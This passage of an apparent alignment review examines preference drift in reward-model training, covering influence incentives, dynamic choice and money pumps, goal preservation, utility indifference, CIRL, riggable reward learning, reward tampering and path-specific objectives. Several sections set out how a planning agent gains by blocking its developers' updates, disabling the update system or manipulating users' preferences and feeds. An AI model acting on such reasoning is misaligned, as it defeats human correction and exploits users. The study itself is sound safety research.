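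The learners that follow independent drift are little help with such a choice, because they adjust after seeing how each meal goes. The assistant paints the house only once, before the later tastes exist, so it would have to predict them from people who have already been through a similar change. Research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* suggests that some changes are predictable. Adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers' approval, while older adults give more weight to emotional stability and close relationships. An assistant helping an eighteen-year-old choose a career could foresee such a shift but would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

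### Objections to the model

All of these cases assume that the developers know every reward function and how each cognitive state leads to the next, which no developer does. Carroll and colleagues reply that this strengthens their conclusion, because the problem of whose preferences should count remains even when nothing is uncertain. The reply is sound, but a model without uncertainty can't be used to compare the size of this problem with that of ordinary mistakes about what people want.

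The examples are also tiny, with invented scores. Carroll and colleagues defend the scores as plausible answers from someone asked to rate each possibility, and treat the examples as proofs that each objective can fail. One counterexample is enough to prove that, but it doesn't show how often the failures would happen, which a developer choosing an objective for a particular product needs to know.

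A more realistic case, added in response to a reviewer, is based on a cooperative cooking game. A player carries onions to pots and plates of soup to a counter, and comes to prefer whichever job they have been doing. Every dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes carrying onions can earn more reward. Under real-time reward, a robot partner gains by blocking the plates until the player switches to onions. Under initial reward, a robot whose partner prefers plates gains by blocking the onions, in case the player comes to enjoy carrying them. The robot influences the player by getting in the way, without any persuasion. But this too is a scenario worked out from the rules of a game, with an assumed formula for how people's preferences change.

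The inaction policy is a more serious difficulty, because natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on it. An assistant can decline to order dinner, but a news feed has to show something. Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example, and admit this is somewhat arbitrary. If the developers instead counted the existing feed as inaction, and that feed was already full of clickbait, a policy that kept showing the same feed would count as having no influence. Carroll and colleagues reply that the inaction policy is still useful for theoretical analysis, and that developers should be more careful about influence where the policy is hard to define.

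## Can an agent whose target is repeatedly replaced act consistently?

When developers retrain a reward model to follow Alice's preferences, they also change the assistant's target, and plans it made earlier may then look like mistakes. For example, the assistant could close her delivery account, reopen it and close it again, so that she gains nothing and is charged a fee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for cases like this, where each choice seems to serve someone's concerns but the series serves them badly. Economists studied such problems in people long before reward models existed.

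### Plans that a later self won't carry out

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person will stick to a plan that was the best one on the day they made it. His person spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and can reconsider at any date. At date $\tau$, they value a plan at

$$\int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

Here $C(t)$ is consumption at time $t$, $u$ is its value at that time, and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how far $t$ is from the present. The weight on each date changes as time passes, so the best plan can change even though the person learns nothing new and foresees everything correctly.

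Suppose someone gives today's pleasure a weight of 1, tomorrow's 0.5 and the day after's 0.4, and can have either 10 units of pleasure tomorrow or 15 the day after. Today they prefer to wait for the 15, which is worth 6 to them, while the 10 is worth 5. Tomorrow the 15 will be worth 7.5 and the 10 will be worth 10, so they will take the 10. If the weights were 1, 0.5 and 0.25, they would prefer the 10 on both days. Strotz proved that plans are sure to hold only if the weights shrink by the same proportion in each period, which he called the harmony case.

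People who don't notice the conflict between their present and future preferences, whom Strotz called spendthrifts, keep making plans and dropping them. Those who do notice can precommit, by removing a future option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, forgoing interest he could have used. Where precommitment isn't possible, people can consider only plans they will follow and choose the best of those. Strotz called this consistent planning, and later writers call it sophisticated choice. He thought people would always prefer to precommit if they were certain about the future, but do so less often in practice because they don't know what they will want and will give something up to keep their options open.

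In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond extended the analysis to any reversal of preferences, including reversals caused by a person's own choices. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reviews Hammond's example of someone thinking of trying an addictive drug. Their first choice is to take it for a while and then stop, their second is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. Once they have started, though, they will prefer to continue. A naive person starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated person foresees that they wouldn't stop and so never starts.

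The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice, in which the person starts, then stops on schedule despite wanting to continue, because that was the plan. Lotito presents this as a real alternative for people. It is harder to imagine for an assistant with a new reward model, because if the assistant still followed its January plan in March, against its March target, the update would not have worked.

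### Paying twice to end up in the same place

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent willingly accepts and that leaves it with what it started with but less money. Money pumps usually exploit circular preferences, but replacing an agent's target can have the same effect. Suppose an agent holds item B and 10 coins, and its target ranks A above B by more than a coin. The agent pays 1 coin to swap B for A. Its developers then install a target that ranks B above A by the same margin, and the agent pays 1 coin to swap back. It now has B and 8 coins, which both targets rank below B and 10 coins. If the developers alternate between the two targets every month, the agent loses a coin a month.

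An agent that pays to swap item B for item A, then pays to swap back when its target changes, may still get something for its money. Suppose each swap costs 1, and the agent's current target values the item it prefers at 4 a month and the other at 1. Over one month under each target, keeping B earns 1 + 4 = 5, while trading twice earns 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. Paying twice is then as reasonable as paying to store a winter coat every spring and retrieve it every autumn. The post *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that money-pump arguments assume preferences that don't vary with time. But if the two swaps are a minute apart, the agent gets almost nothing from owning A and has wasted its money.

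The benefits an agent enjoys between switches don't always justify the switching. In the example of Alice's house, yellow scores 3 points a year and white 1 until her tastes reverse after two years. Suppose she can now repaint at a cost equal to 10 points. An assistant that optimises her present tastes paints the house yellow. Two years later, the retrained assistant has eight years ahead of it and would gain 2 points a year from white, so it repaints the house.

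| Plan | Early tastes throughout | Tastes at the time | Later tastes throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, then repaint white | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| White for ten years | 10 | 26 | 30 |
| Yellow for ten years | 30 | 14 | 10 |

In every column, painting the house white at the start scores higher than painting it twice. Two yellow years can gain at most 4 points over two white ones, which is less than the second coat subtracts.

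An assistant that foresaw the second coat would avoid this loss. *Money Pump with Foresight* shows that foresight also stops the standard pump for circular preferences, although it can't stop a modified pump with a persistent exploiter. Foresight isn't always enough when targets change, either. Suppose the January assistant can give up 10 points to move fifty of next winter's dinners from burgers to salads, and the March assistant can give up 10 to move fifty back. At 1.5 points a dinner, each gains 75 points by its own scores from making its change, whatever the other does. Both therefore act, even if they foresee that the menu will stay the same and each will end up 10 points worse off than if neither had acted.

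### Whether an agent has to agree with its past self

These losses don't prove that the agent is irrational. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that what someone ought to think now doesn't depend directly on what they thought at other times. Hedden holds that past attitudes matter only through their effects on the person's present state of mind, and that beliefs about one's own attitudes at other times should play the same role as beliefs about other people's attitudes.

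One argument that the requirements of rationality shouldn't depend on personal identity uses a teletransporter that destroys a traveller in New York and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. We can work out what each duplicate ought to believe from its present evidence without first settling which of them, if either, is the traveller. The argument suits AI systems rather well, since it isn't obvious whether a retrained model is the same agent as before.

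Hedden's article is about belief, but Doody's *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (2019) sets out the same view for choices. On that view, the January and March assistants are like two employees with different instructions, who may undo each other's work without either making an error. Podgorski's *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016) objects that some requirements apply to processes that take time, such as reasoning. Hedden's *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* allows that there may be such requirements, but only as consequences of more basic ones that apply at a single moment.

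If Hedden is right, we need to explain why it seems so foolish to pay to swap a banana for an apple and then pay to swap back. Doody compares two game shows. In one, you slightly prefer a beach holiday, so you put a $50 voucher in the box with that prize, but then you feel like skiing and take the other box. In the other, you bet the voucher on where a die roll has placed the prize you want, and lose. Both bets were reasonable when you made them, provided that in the first you thought your preference was at least as likely to last as to change. You end up without the voucher both times, but only the change of heart looks irrational.

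Doody explains this by saying that people want to tell flattering but believable stories about themselves, and that someone who has changed their mind could have hidden it by taking the box with the voucher. Fickleness is unflattering partly because fickle people are hard to predict and so make poor teammates. Being hard to predict is a practical fault in an assistant too. Even if each version of the assistant is perfectly rational, Alice still pays for two coats of paint.

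### Why a planning agent might resist its own update

An assistant with enough foresight could avoid the second coat by painting the house white. But it would score far higher on its present target by painting the house yellow and stopping the developers from retraining it. That plan earns 30 points instead of 10, so blocking the update is worthwhile if doing so loses fewer than 20 points. This is Strotz's precommitment, except that the change being blocked is the developers' update rather than a shift in the person's own preferences.

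The general argument goes back to Steve Omohundro, who claimed in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system also pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. That kind, which they call realistic, values an action at time $t$ at

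$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is the score that the agent's present utility function gives to the next outcome, $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy the agent will follow at the next step. The last term is the expected future utility of that policy, measured by the agent's *present* utility function. A realistic agent therefore predicts how a change of goal would alter its behaviour, but judges the result by the goal it has now. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent will only change itself in ways that leave its choices just as good by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it.

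Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it scores each outcome by the utility function it will have by then. Such an agent does best by giving itself a utility function that assigns the maximum value to everything. In their example, a chess program exploits a bug in its text interface to set its own utility to 1, after which it has no reason to play well.

The last kind, the ignorant agent, assumes that its present policy will make all its future choices. It sees nothing to gain or lose by changing itself, so it may change itself by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits. It resembles Strotz's naive planner, while the realistic agent resembles a person who foresees the conflict and would like to bind themselves in advance.

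The proofs cover changes that an agent makes to itself, but not changes that other people make to it. Still, Everitt and colleagues warn designers that a realistic agent with a faulty utility function will resist correction. They also mention two cases that are closer to a drifting reward model. An agent that learns people's values by changing its own utility function will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also have an incentive to stop exploring, because experimenting usually lowers expected utility. A learner that has to follow Alice's drifting tastes needs to keep learning and exploring.

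It is unclear how far this applies to actual systems. The theorems describe a perfect optimiser that knows what every change to itself would do and can make any change at any time. An assistant trained to earn a good rating on its next reply may not plan as far ahead as its next update. *The alignment stability problem* adds that an agent may drift even while guarding its goals, because continued learning will probably change how it understands them. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect agents that plan well over long periods to resist change, but it does not show that they would succeed in staying the same.

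### Paying the agent not to care

Utility indifference is a way to remove an agent's reason to resist updates by crediting it, at the moment of each update, with exactly what it expects to lose. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed it, and Soares and colleagues examined it in 2015 in work on corrigibility, the property of letting designers correct a system.

Let $V_{\text{keep}}$ be what the agent expects to earn from then on if its target stays the same, and $V_{\text{swap}}$ what it expects if the update goes ahead. Both use its present scores. If the update has probability $p$ and comes with a bonus of $V_{\text{keep}} - V_{\text{swap}}$, the agent expects

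$$p\,(V_{\text{swap}} + V_{\text{keep}} - V_{\text{swap}}) + (1-p)\,V_{\text{keep}} = V_{\text{keep}}$$

The agent's expected value no longer depends on the probability of an update, so the agent gains nothing by raising or lowering that probability. For the yellow house, the last eight years are worth 24 by the early tastes if there is no update, and 8 − 10 = −2 if there is one, because the new version repaints. A bonus of 26 when the update happens brings the total back to 24.

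But $V_{\text{keep}}$ is also the value the agent would expect if no update were ever coming, so it plans as if none were. It paints the house yellow and does not resist the update two years later, and its successor paints the house white. Indifference has turned a foresighted planner into a naive one, and Alice gets the plan that ranks below a white house in every column of the table. The bonus counts only in the agent's own calculation and does not benefit her.

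An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the update system working, and would switch off the computer that delivers updates if doing so saved a penny. The developers also have to set the bonus correctly. If they set it at 30 instead of 26, the agent gains 4 points by provoking an update.

### Looking less far ahead

A simpler remedy is to stop the agent from caring about what happens after the update. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 in the formula for the realistic agent removes the term containing the next policy, so the agent has no reason to protect its present target. An assistant that counts only the current year still paints the house yellow, but it won't spend anything to keep it yellow. Like the ignorant agent, however, it has no reason to avoid damaging its later self.

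A moderately short horizon works less well if it moves forward with the present. On the first day, an assistant that always looks two years ahead has no reason to block the update. A year later, its window includes one year before the update and one after. Allowing the update then scores 3 + 1 − 10 = −6 and blocking it scores 6, so the assistant prefers to block it.

The developers could instead make every planning window end at the next update. The assistant would then have no reason to influence what its successor does. But it would also ignore any effects of its actions after the update, so it would be unsuitable for choosing paint or managing Alice's savings unless somebody added a separate estimate of what those effects are worth. That estimate would have to use somebody's tastes, and if it used the present ones, the assistant would again have a reason to resist the update.

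### Treating the update as evidence

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and an AI agent share a single reward function that never changes. The person knows this function, but the agent is uncertain about it and has to infer it from what the person does. A new reward model therefore gives the agent better information about the same goal.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice's reward function gives salads 2 and burgers 0.5, and a 40% chance that it is the other way round. Serving salads gives an average reward of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4 per dinner. If Alice tells the assistant which is right, it can get 2 every time. Her correction raises the average reward by 0.6 per dinner, so the assistant has a reason to seek it and none to block it.

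The post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* discusses an AI system that doesn't know whether a person wants cake or death. Death is easier to provide, so the system tricks the person into saying "death". Rohin Shah, whose comments the post quotes, replies that an optimal system in CIRL wouldn't do this. The average of the beliefs it expects to hold after asking must equal its current belief, so it can't expect to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. An answer that it knows it forced gives it no information about what the person wants.

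All of this depends on there being one reward function to discover. CIRL requires the reward to stay fixed within an episode, the stretch of interaction over which the system plans. Shah accepts that the resulting policy may do badly if the person's wants change during an episode.

An assistant that assumes Alice's tastes are fixed adapts slowly when they change. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that she always favours salads by 1.5 points or that she always favours burgers by 1.5, and starts with even odds. Each salad she picks multiplies the odds on the first possibility by about 4.5, and each burger divides them by the same amount. In January she makes 100 choices and picks 82 salads. That is 64 more salads than burgers, which raises the odds to more than $10^{41}$ to 1. When her tastes reverse in March, she has to make about another 100 choices before the assistant returns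 to even odds.

Besides learning slowly, the assistant loses its reason to welcome correction, because by the end of January it is no longer uncertain. It now expects to lose 1.5 points for every burger that the new version serves after a March update, so it has the same reason to resist the update as any other agent with a snapshot. Starting a new episode in March would restore its uncertainty, but a system that planned beyond the end of the episode would see the restart as a threat to its goal.

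The reward function could instead depend on circumstances, as in the breakfast example, so the post concludes that calling a reward fixed "doesn't mean much". Its example is people who would refuse heroin if asked first but would ask for more once given it. A system that assumes people know their own reward functions has to find one that explains both answers. One candidate assigns value to heroin for anyone who receives it before being asked. A system that settled on this function would rate forcing the drug on people as the best policy, without any part of the system tricking another.

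The post contrasts this case with that of someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but might come to love them after a few tries. Most people wouldn't mind an assistant that gently argued for trying one. To treat the two cases differently, the system needs assumptions about which changes of preference count, and it can't get those from the person's behaviour alone. Shah agrees that assistance games, the wider family that includes CIRL, don't come close to solving this. He defends only the narrower claim that an optimal system won't rig what it learns relative to its starting beliefs.

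### Which updates leave a plan intact

Strotz's harmony case is one case of a general condition. A plan survives an update if the new target ranks all the ways of continuing it in the same order as the old one did. Doubling every score preserves the order, and so does adding the same amount to every remaining step when the number of steps is fixed. But a change from salads to burgers, or from yellow to white, reverses it. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which a consumer with changing tastes never revises a plan. Under those conditions, naive and sophisticated choice lead to the same plan, and an unchanging utility function could have produced it.

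An agent can also act consistently through updates that only bring new information, if it treats them as information. An assistant that plans to "serve salads unless Alice's answers point to burgers" is still following its plan when it switches to burgers. Retraining the reward model on better data about an unchanged reward has the same result, provided the assistant aims at the reward and treats the model as an estimate of it.

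A tracking target can also pass if the assistant's objective is real-time reward, which stays the same when Alice's tastes change. The assistant always ranks its remaining steps as it did at the beginning, so it has no successor with a different goal to guard against. In the house example, it forecasts the change in Alice's tastes and chooses white at once, for 26 points. This requires the ability to forecast her tastes, and if the assistant can also influence them, it may have a reason to steer them.

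Periodic retraining produces a series of snapshots of the user's preferences, and an assistant using one of them plans as if today's tastes will last. Retraining more often doesn't help with choices that are hard to reverse. If a user likes yellow now but will later tire of it, an assistant retrained every night would still paint the house yellow on the first day.

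## When does a system gain by changing the preferences it is scored on?

An assistant that can forecast Alice's tastes may also be able to forecast how its own behaviour would change them. If its future scores will depend on her future tastes, it can raise those scores either by serving meals she likes or by getting her to like meals that are easy to serve. The main argument against tracking targets is that they can reward the second method.

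Suppose shops often run out of the ingredients for Alice's favourite salads, so an average dinner earns 1 point. Burgers are always available, and if she came to love them, an average dinner would earn 2. The assistant could change her tastes by criticising salads for ten evenings, but this would annoy her so much that she would give each of those dinners 0. Over $H$ dinners, leaving her alone earns $H$ points and changing her tastes earns $2(H-10)$, which is more when $H > 20$. Over a year, changing her tastes earns 710 points instead of 365.

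The reward model in this example measures Alice's tastes correctly every evening, and she does enjoy the burgers in the end. The incentive to change her tastes comes from scoring each evening by the tastes she has at the time and adding up the scores.

### What counts as influence

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, under which the system does nothing, as the baseline. A policy $\pi$ influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the sequences of cognitive states they might go through:

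$$P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. If at least one optimal policy does not influence the person, there is no incentive in this sense, although the system might still learn one that does.

A system can also influence people by keeping their preferences from changing. For example, an assistant might keep Alice fond of salads when she would otherwise have moved on to burgers. It could have a reason to do so if her later tastes would be harder to satisfy.

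The definition also covers influence that is only a side effect. Suppose developers reward a recommender only for being unpredictable. The best policy recommends items at random, and the objective doesn't depend on what users like. But if random recommendations broaden users' tastes, every optimal policy influences users, so the objective creates an influence incentive.

Other researchers reserve the word "incentive" for cases where changing the person is a means to a higher score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) links this narrower idea to intention, proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from the agent's decision, through that outcome, to its utility. The assistant that talks down salads has such a path through Alice's tastes, because her new tastes produce the extra points, while the random recommender has no such path through people's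 tastes. Several proposed repairs remove only the narrower kind of incentive.

### Why influence pays over long periods

Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the salad example. It applies to a DR-MDP with finitely many states and actions that meets three conditions:

- The person has only two possible cognitive states, and starts in the first.
- The outcome of every action is certain, and the person moves to the second cognitive state only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a situation it can reach.
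- The person can never go back.

Let $\bar r$ be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited future. The theorem compares the average that some policy achieves after the change with the best average the system could achieve without ever causing it. If

$$\bar r_{\text{after influence}}-\bar r_{\text{best without influence}}>\epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the planning horizon is long enough.

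In the proof, the system gives up reward once to influence preferences, then gains at every later step. With finitely many states, it can reach the influencing action in a limited number of steps, so it loses at most a fixed amount $C$ of reward. If the average gain per step is $g$, the total advantage of influence over $H$ steps is at least about $gH-C$, which is positive once $H$ exceeds $C/g$. In the salad example, $g$ is 1 and $C$ is 20.

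The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bob's preferences change back after one step without conspiracy theories, so the theorem doesn't cover his case, but real-time reward still favours converting him.

The theorem shows that a system with a long enough horizon will change people whenever this raises the average, however strongly they object at first, because their objection adds only a fixed amount to $C$. It does not imply that the influence is bad, since a music teacher who gets a bored pupil to love the piano could satisfy every condition.

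The size of $g$ also depends on where the developers set the zero point for each version's scores. As in Bob's case, the person's choices don't reveal that point. This weakens any claim that the assistant makes Alice better off by changing her, but the warning still applies because the system optimises whatever scores it receives.

The theorem also concerns undiscounted totals, but many systems discount later rewards, and a steep discount has much the same effect as a short horizon. If each dinner counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, changing Alice's tastes is worthwhile over an unlimited future only when $2\gamma^{10}>1$, which means $\gamma$ above about 0.93.

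### Clickbait and other short-term influence

If a system gains from influencing preferences only over long periods, developers might try to prevent that influence by giving the system a short horizon. Some researchers have recommended this, while others have recommended longer horizons for the same purpose. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these recommendations by distinguishing three effects of the horizon.

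A system that plans only five steps ahead can't discover a way of changing Alice's preferences that takes ten. The planning horizon also affects whether the gains from influence have time to outweigh the initial losses, as in Theorem 1. Both effects favour short horizons as a way to limit influence. But a longer horizon can also discourage influence when it includes later losses that a short one leaves out.

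Their example is a news feed that can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the feed. Suppose a trusting user gives news 3 points and clickbait 5, while a disillusioned one gives news 1 and clickbait 0, and trust never returns. A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait, because 5 is more than 3. Over two steps, the plans compare as follows:

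| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| News, then clickbait | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| News, then news | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Clickbait, then news | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Clickbait, then clickbait | 5 + 0 = 5 |

A system that looks two steps ahead therefore shows news first and plans to show clickbait at the last step. If it makes a new two-step plan after every step, it never reaches the last step of a plan, so it keeps showing news. In this example, extending the horizon from one step to two prevents the influence that the one-step horizon produces.

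YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. But longer horizons could also reward slower kinds of influence, such as building a habit that users find hard to break. A feed can influence people in many ways at once, and each is rewarded over its own range of horizons, so shortening the horizon to prevent addiction may bring back clickbait.

The range of horizons that favour influence can also have an upper end. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is better for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and worse for any other. In another example, influence is better for every odd horizon and worse for every even one. That case doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the long-run averages with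 and without influence are equal. Such switching is unlikely in practice, but it rules out any general formula for a safe horizon.

### Rigging what the system learns

So far, the system has known exactly what the person wants at each moment. A system that has to learn its reward function from people can also gain by steering what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to protect such learning.

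A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if it only uncovers facts that the agent's actions can't change. Formally, there must be a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions $R$ given the true environment $\mu$, and what the agent learns from a history $h$ must follow from its beliefs about $\mu$:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

A process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent ends up with, averaged over everything it might observe, is the same under every policy.

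The example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Being a banker earns 10 and being a doctor earns 1, so the child would score better with the banker's goal. Which kind of learning this is depends on what the parents would answer:

| What the parents would answer | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Kind of learning |
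|---|---|---|
| Both would say "banker" or both "doctor", with even odds | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each would say either, with independent even odds | Can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

When the parents answer independently, they may disagree. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right goal depends on which parent the child asks. No fact settles it before the child asks, so the process is influenceable. But the child doesn't know which parent would give which answer and can't shift the odds towards either career.

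Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced, and a system can gain by influencing them. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can choose to swap the two rewards, so that it earns 1 when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

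An assistant could influence Alice in a similar way without changing how often she wants burgers. It might make her want burgers on days when they are easy to get and salads on other days. Her average tastes would stay the same, but what she wanted each day would depend on what was convenient for the assistant.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, and so the same optimal behaviour, if they allow enough possible environments. However, the new process may need strange goals, which makes the result less reassuring. In the example of the independent parents, one of these goals is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

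Riggable learning has worse results. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever the goal. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker then scores 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father and becoming a doctor scores only 1. But if either goal were fixed in advance, asking the father would be better, since a banker would score 10 instead of 9 and a doctor 1 instead of 0. The child gives up a point under both goals to be scored on the one with the higher reward. An agent that maximises reward under an unriggable learning process never makes such a sacrifice.

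An agent may also avoid learning what people want. In a small grid world, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that could fetch money for a banker or a stethoscope for a doctor, and could ask either of two parents which goal to pursue. Both would have said "doctor", but until the agent asked, its score was an average of the rewards for the two goals. It avoided both parents and took the money, which scored 4.9 on that average. Under the doctor reward, this scored −0.1, whereas going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

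Some behaviour that looks like rigging is acceptable. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* describes a medical system that predicts an operation would help a patient but is not allowed to operate without consent. Such a system gains by persuading the patient to agree, and many people would want a doctor to try. The hard part is defining which kinds of persuasion leave the consent genuine.

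### Why independent drift escapes the argument

When a person's preferences drift entirely independently of what the system does, no policy can influence them, so no objective can create an incentive to do so. If Alice will start to love burgers in March whatever the assistant does, the assistant loses 10 points and gains nothing by talking down salads for ten evenings.

This supports the case for tracking targets, but only when the drift is independent of the system's actions. Even weak influence can bring the problem back. Suppose a remark in praise of burgers loses 1 point because it annoys Alice, but has a 1% chance of permanently converting her to burgers, which would add 1 point to every later dinner. The remark raises the expected total score if more than 100 dinners remain. A system with a long horizon can therefore exploit an effect too small for anyone to notice in the data.

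The system may also be able to change what Alice says without changing what she wants, for example by asking leading questions. Her preferences would then drift independently of the system, but the reward function it learns from her answers would still be riggable.

A system with many users can also gain by changing who those users are. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study changes that an algorithm causes in its own data. A crash-prediction system trained in summer will meet snowy roads in winter whatever it does, but a news recommender can influence who uses it. If people with extreme views are easier to predict, inflammatory articles that attract them and drive moderates away will raise the recommender's accuracy, even if no individual changes their mind. So even when each person's preferences drift independently of the system,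 the system can still affect its scores by changing the mixture of people who supply them.

### Scoring the future by today's preferences

A direct fix is to stop using later preferences to score later outcomes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses agents that use their current reward function to judge every future outcome when planning. When the reward function changes, the agent uses the new one from then on. Alice's assistant would gain nothing by talking down salads, because it would still plan using the January scores for those future burgers.

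The result depends on how the agent predicts its own later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function wrongly favours rocks. The user corrects the reward function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

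An ordinary agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that scores the future by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour, avoids the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its goal will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user or a correction, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

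These two agents correspond to the realistic and ignorant agents described earlier, so the second loses its foresight along with its incentive to steer people.

The repair has another weakness when a person's preferences are what changes. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee requires that the reward function have no direct effect on the rest of the world. That is reasonable for a program that calculates scores, but people act on their preferences. This is why an assistant that scored everything by Charlie's original target for drinking water still gained by raising the target.

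### Ignoring the route through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, deal with this problem by tracing how an action affects the score in a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. The system can have a reason to control Alice's preferences only if a path runs from its action through her preferences to its score. They therefore give the system credit only for effects along paths that don't pass through her preferences.

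To calculate this, they compare an action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$. If $Z_{\bar a}$ stands for the preferences the person would have had after the default action, the system maximises the expected value of

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

The objective uses a prediction of the rest of the world as it would be after $a$, but inserts preferences that don't depend on $a$. In effect, it treats induced drift as independent of the system's action. This also covers Charlie, since the calculation ignores any extra water he drinks because of a higher target.

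The path-specific objective still lets the system respond when people change. In a test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but someone is standing on the short route, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long route unless the person has already fallen in by accident, in which case it takes the short one. Similarly, an assistant could serve Alice burgers if she came to like them on her own, but it would have no reason to make her like them.

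Developers have to decide how to fill in $Z_{\bar a}$. They can simulate how preferences would develop under a default policy, use a rule of thumb for how preferences usually change, or hold them at their current values. Experiments alone can't reveal the quantities in the objective, except for effects within a single step, so developers also have to trust a model of how people change.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a closely related repair for riggable learning, which they illustrate with an instruction in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes there in an hour's time can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise what someone *would have* written had nobody turned it on, its own message is no evidence of what that would have been. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent may ignore a person's real change of mind if it wouldn't have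 happened with the agent turned off. If Alice discovers a love of cooking through her assistant, the assistant would go on treating her as someone who doesn't cook.

A system with no incentive to change people's preferences can still change them as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former because it leaves people free to change their minds in response to good arguments. Because of such side effects, Farquhar and colleagues claim safety only where preferences are *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions. This seems less plausible for someone who gets most of their advice from one assistant.

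Their own simulation shows how the condition can fail. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which in this simulation is enough to narrow their interests.

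Farquhar and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which the articles that most interest someone, given their present views, would also radicalise them. A recommender could then radicalise people without gaining anything from the change in their views. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition this is still an influence incentive, because every optimal policy has that effect. Neither the narrower definition nor the repair covers this case.

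The objective has a drawback even where preferences are stable. A tutor built with this objective would get no credit for getting a pupil to enjoy mathematics, or for the extra work the pupil did as a result.

### Hiding the incentive from the learner

Developers can also leave the incentive in place and use a learning method that doesn't teach the system to act on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's performance, and *hidden* if the system wouldn't learn it even with unlimited training. A recommender trained only on whether the next click matches its prediction may never learn to raise its accuracy by making users more predictable.

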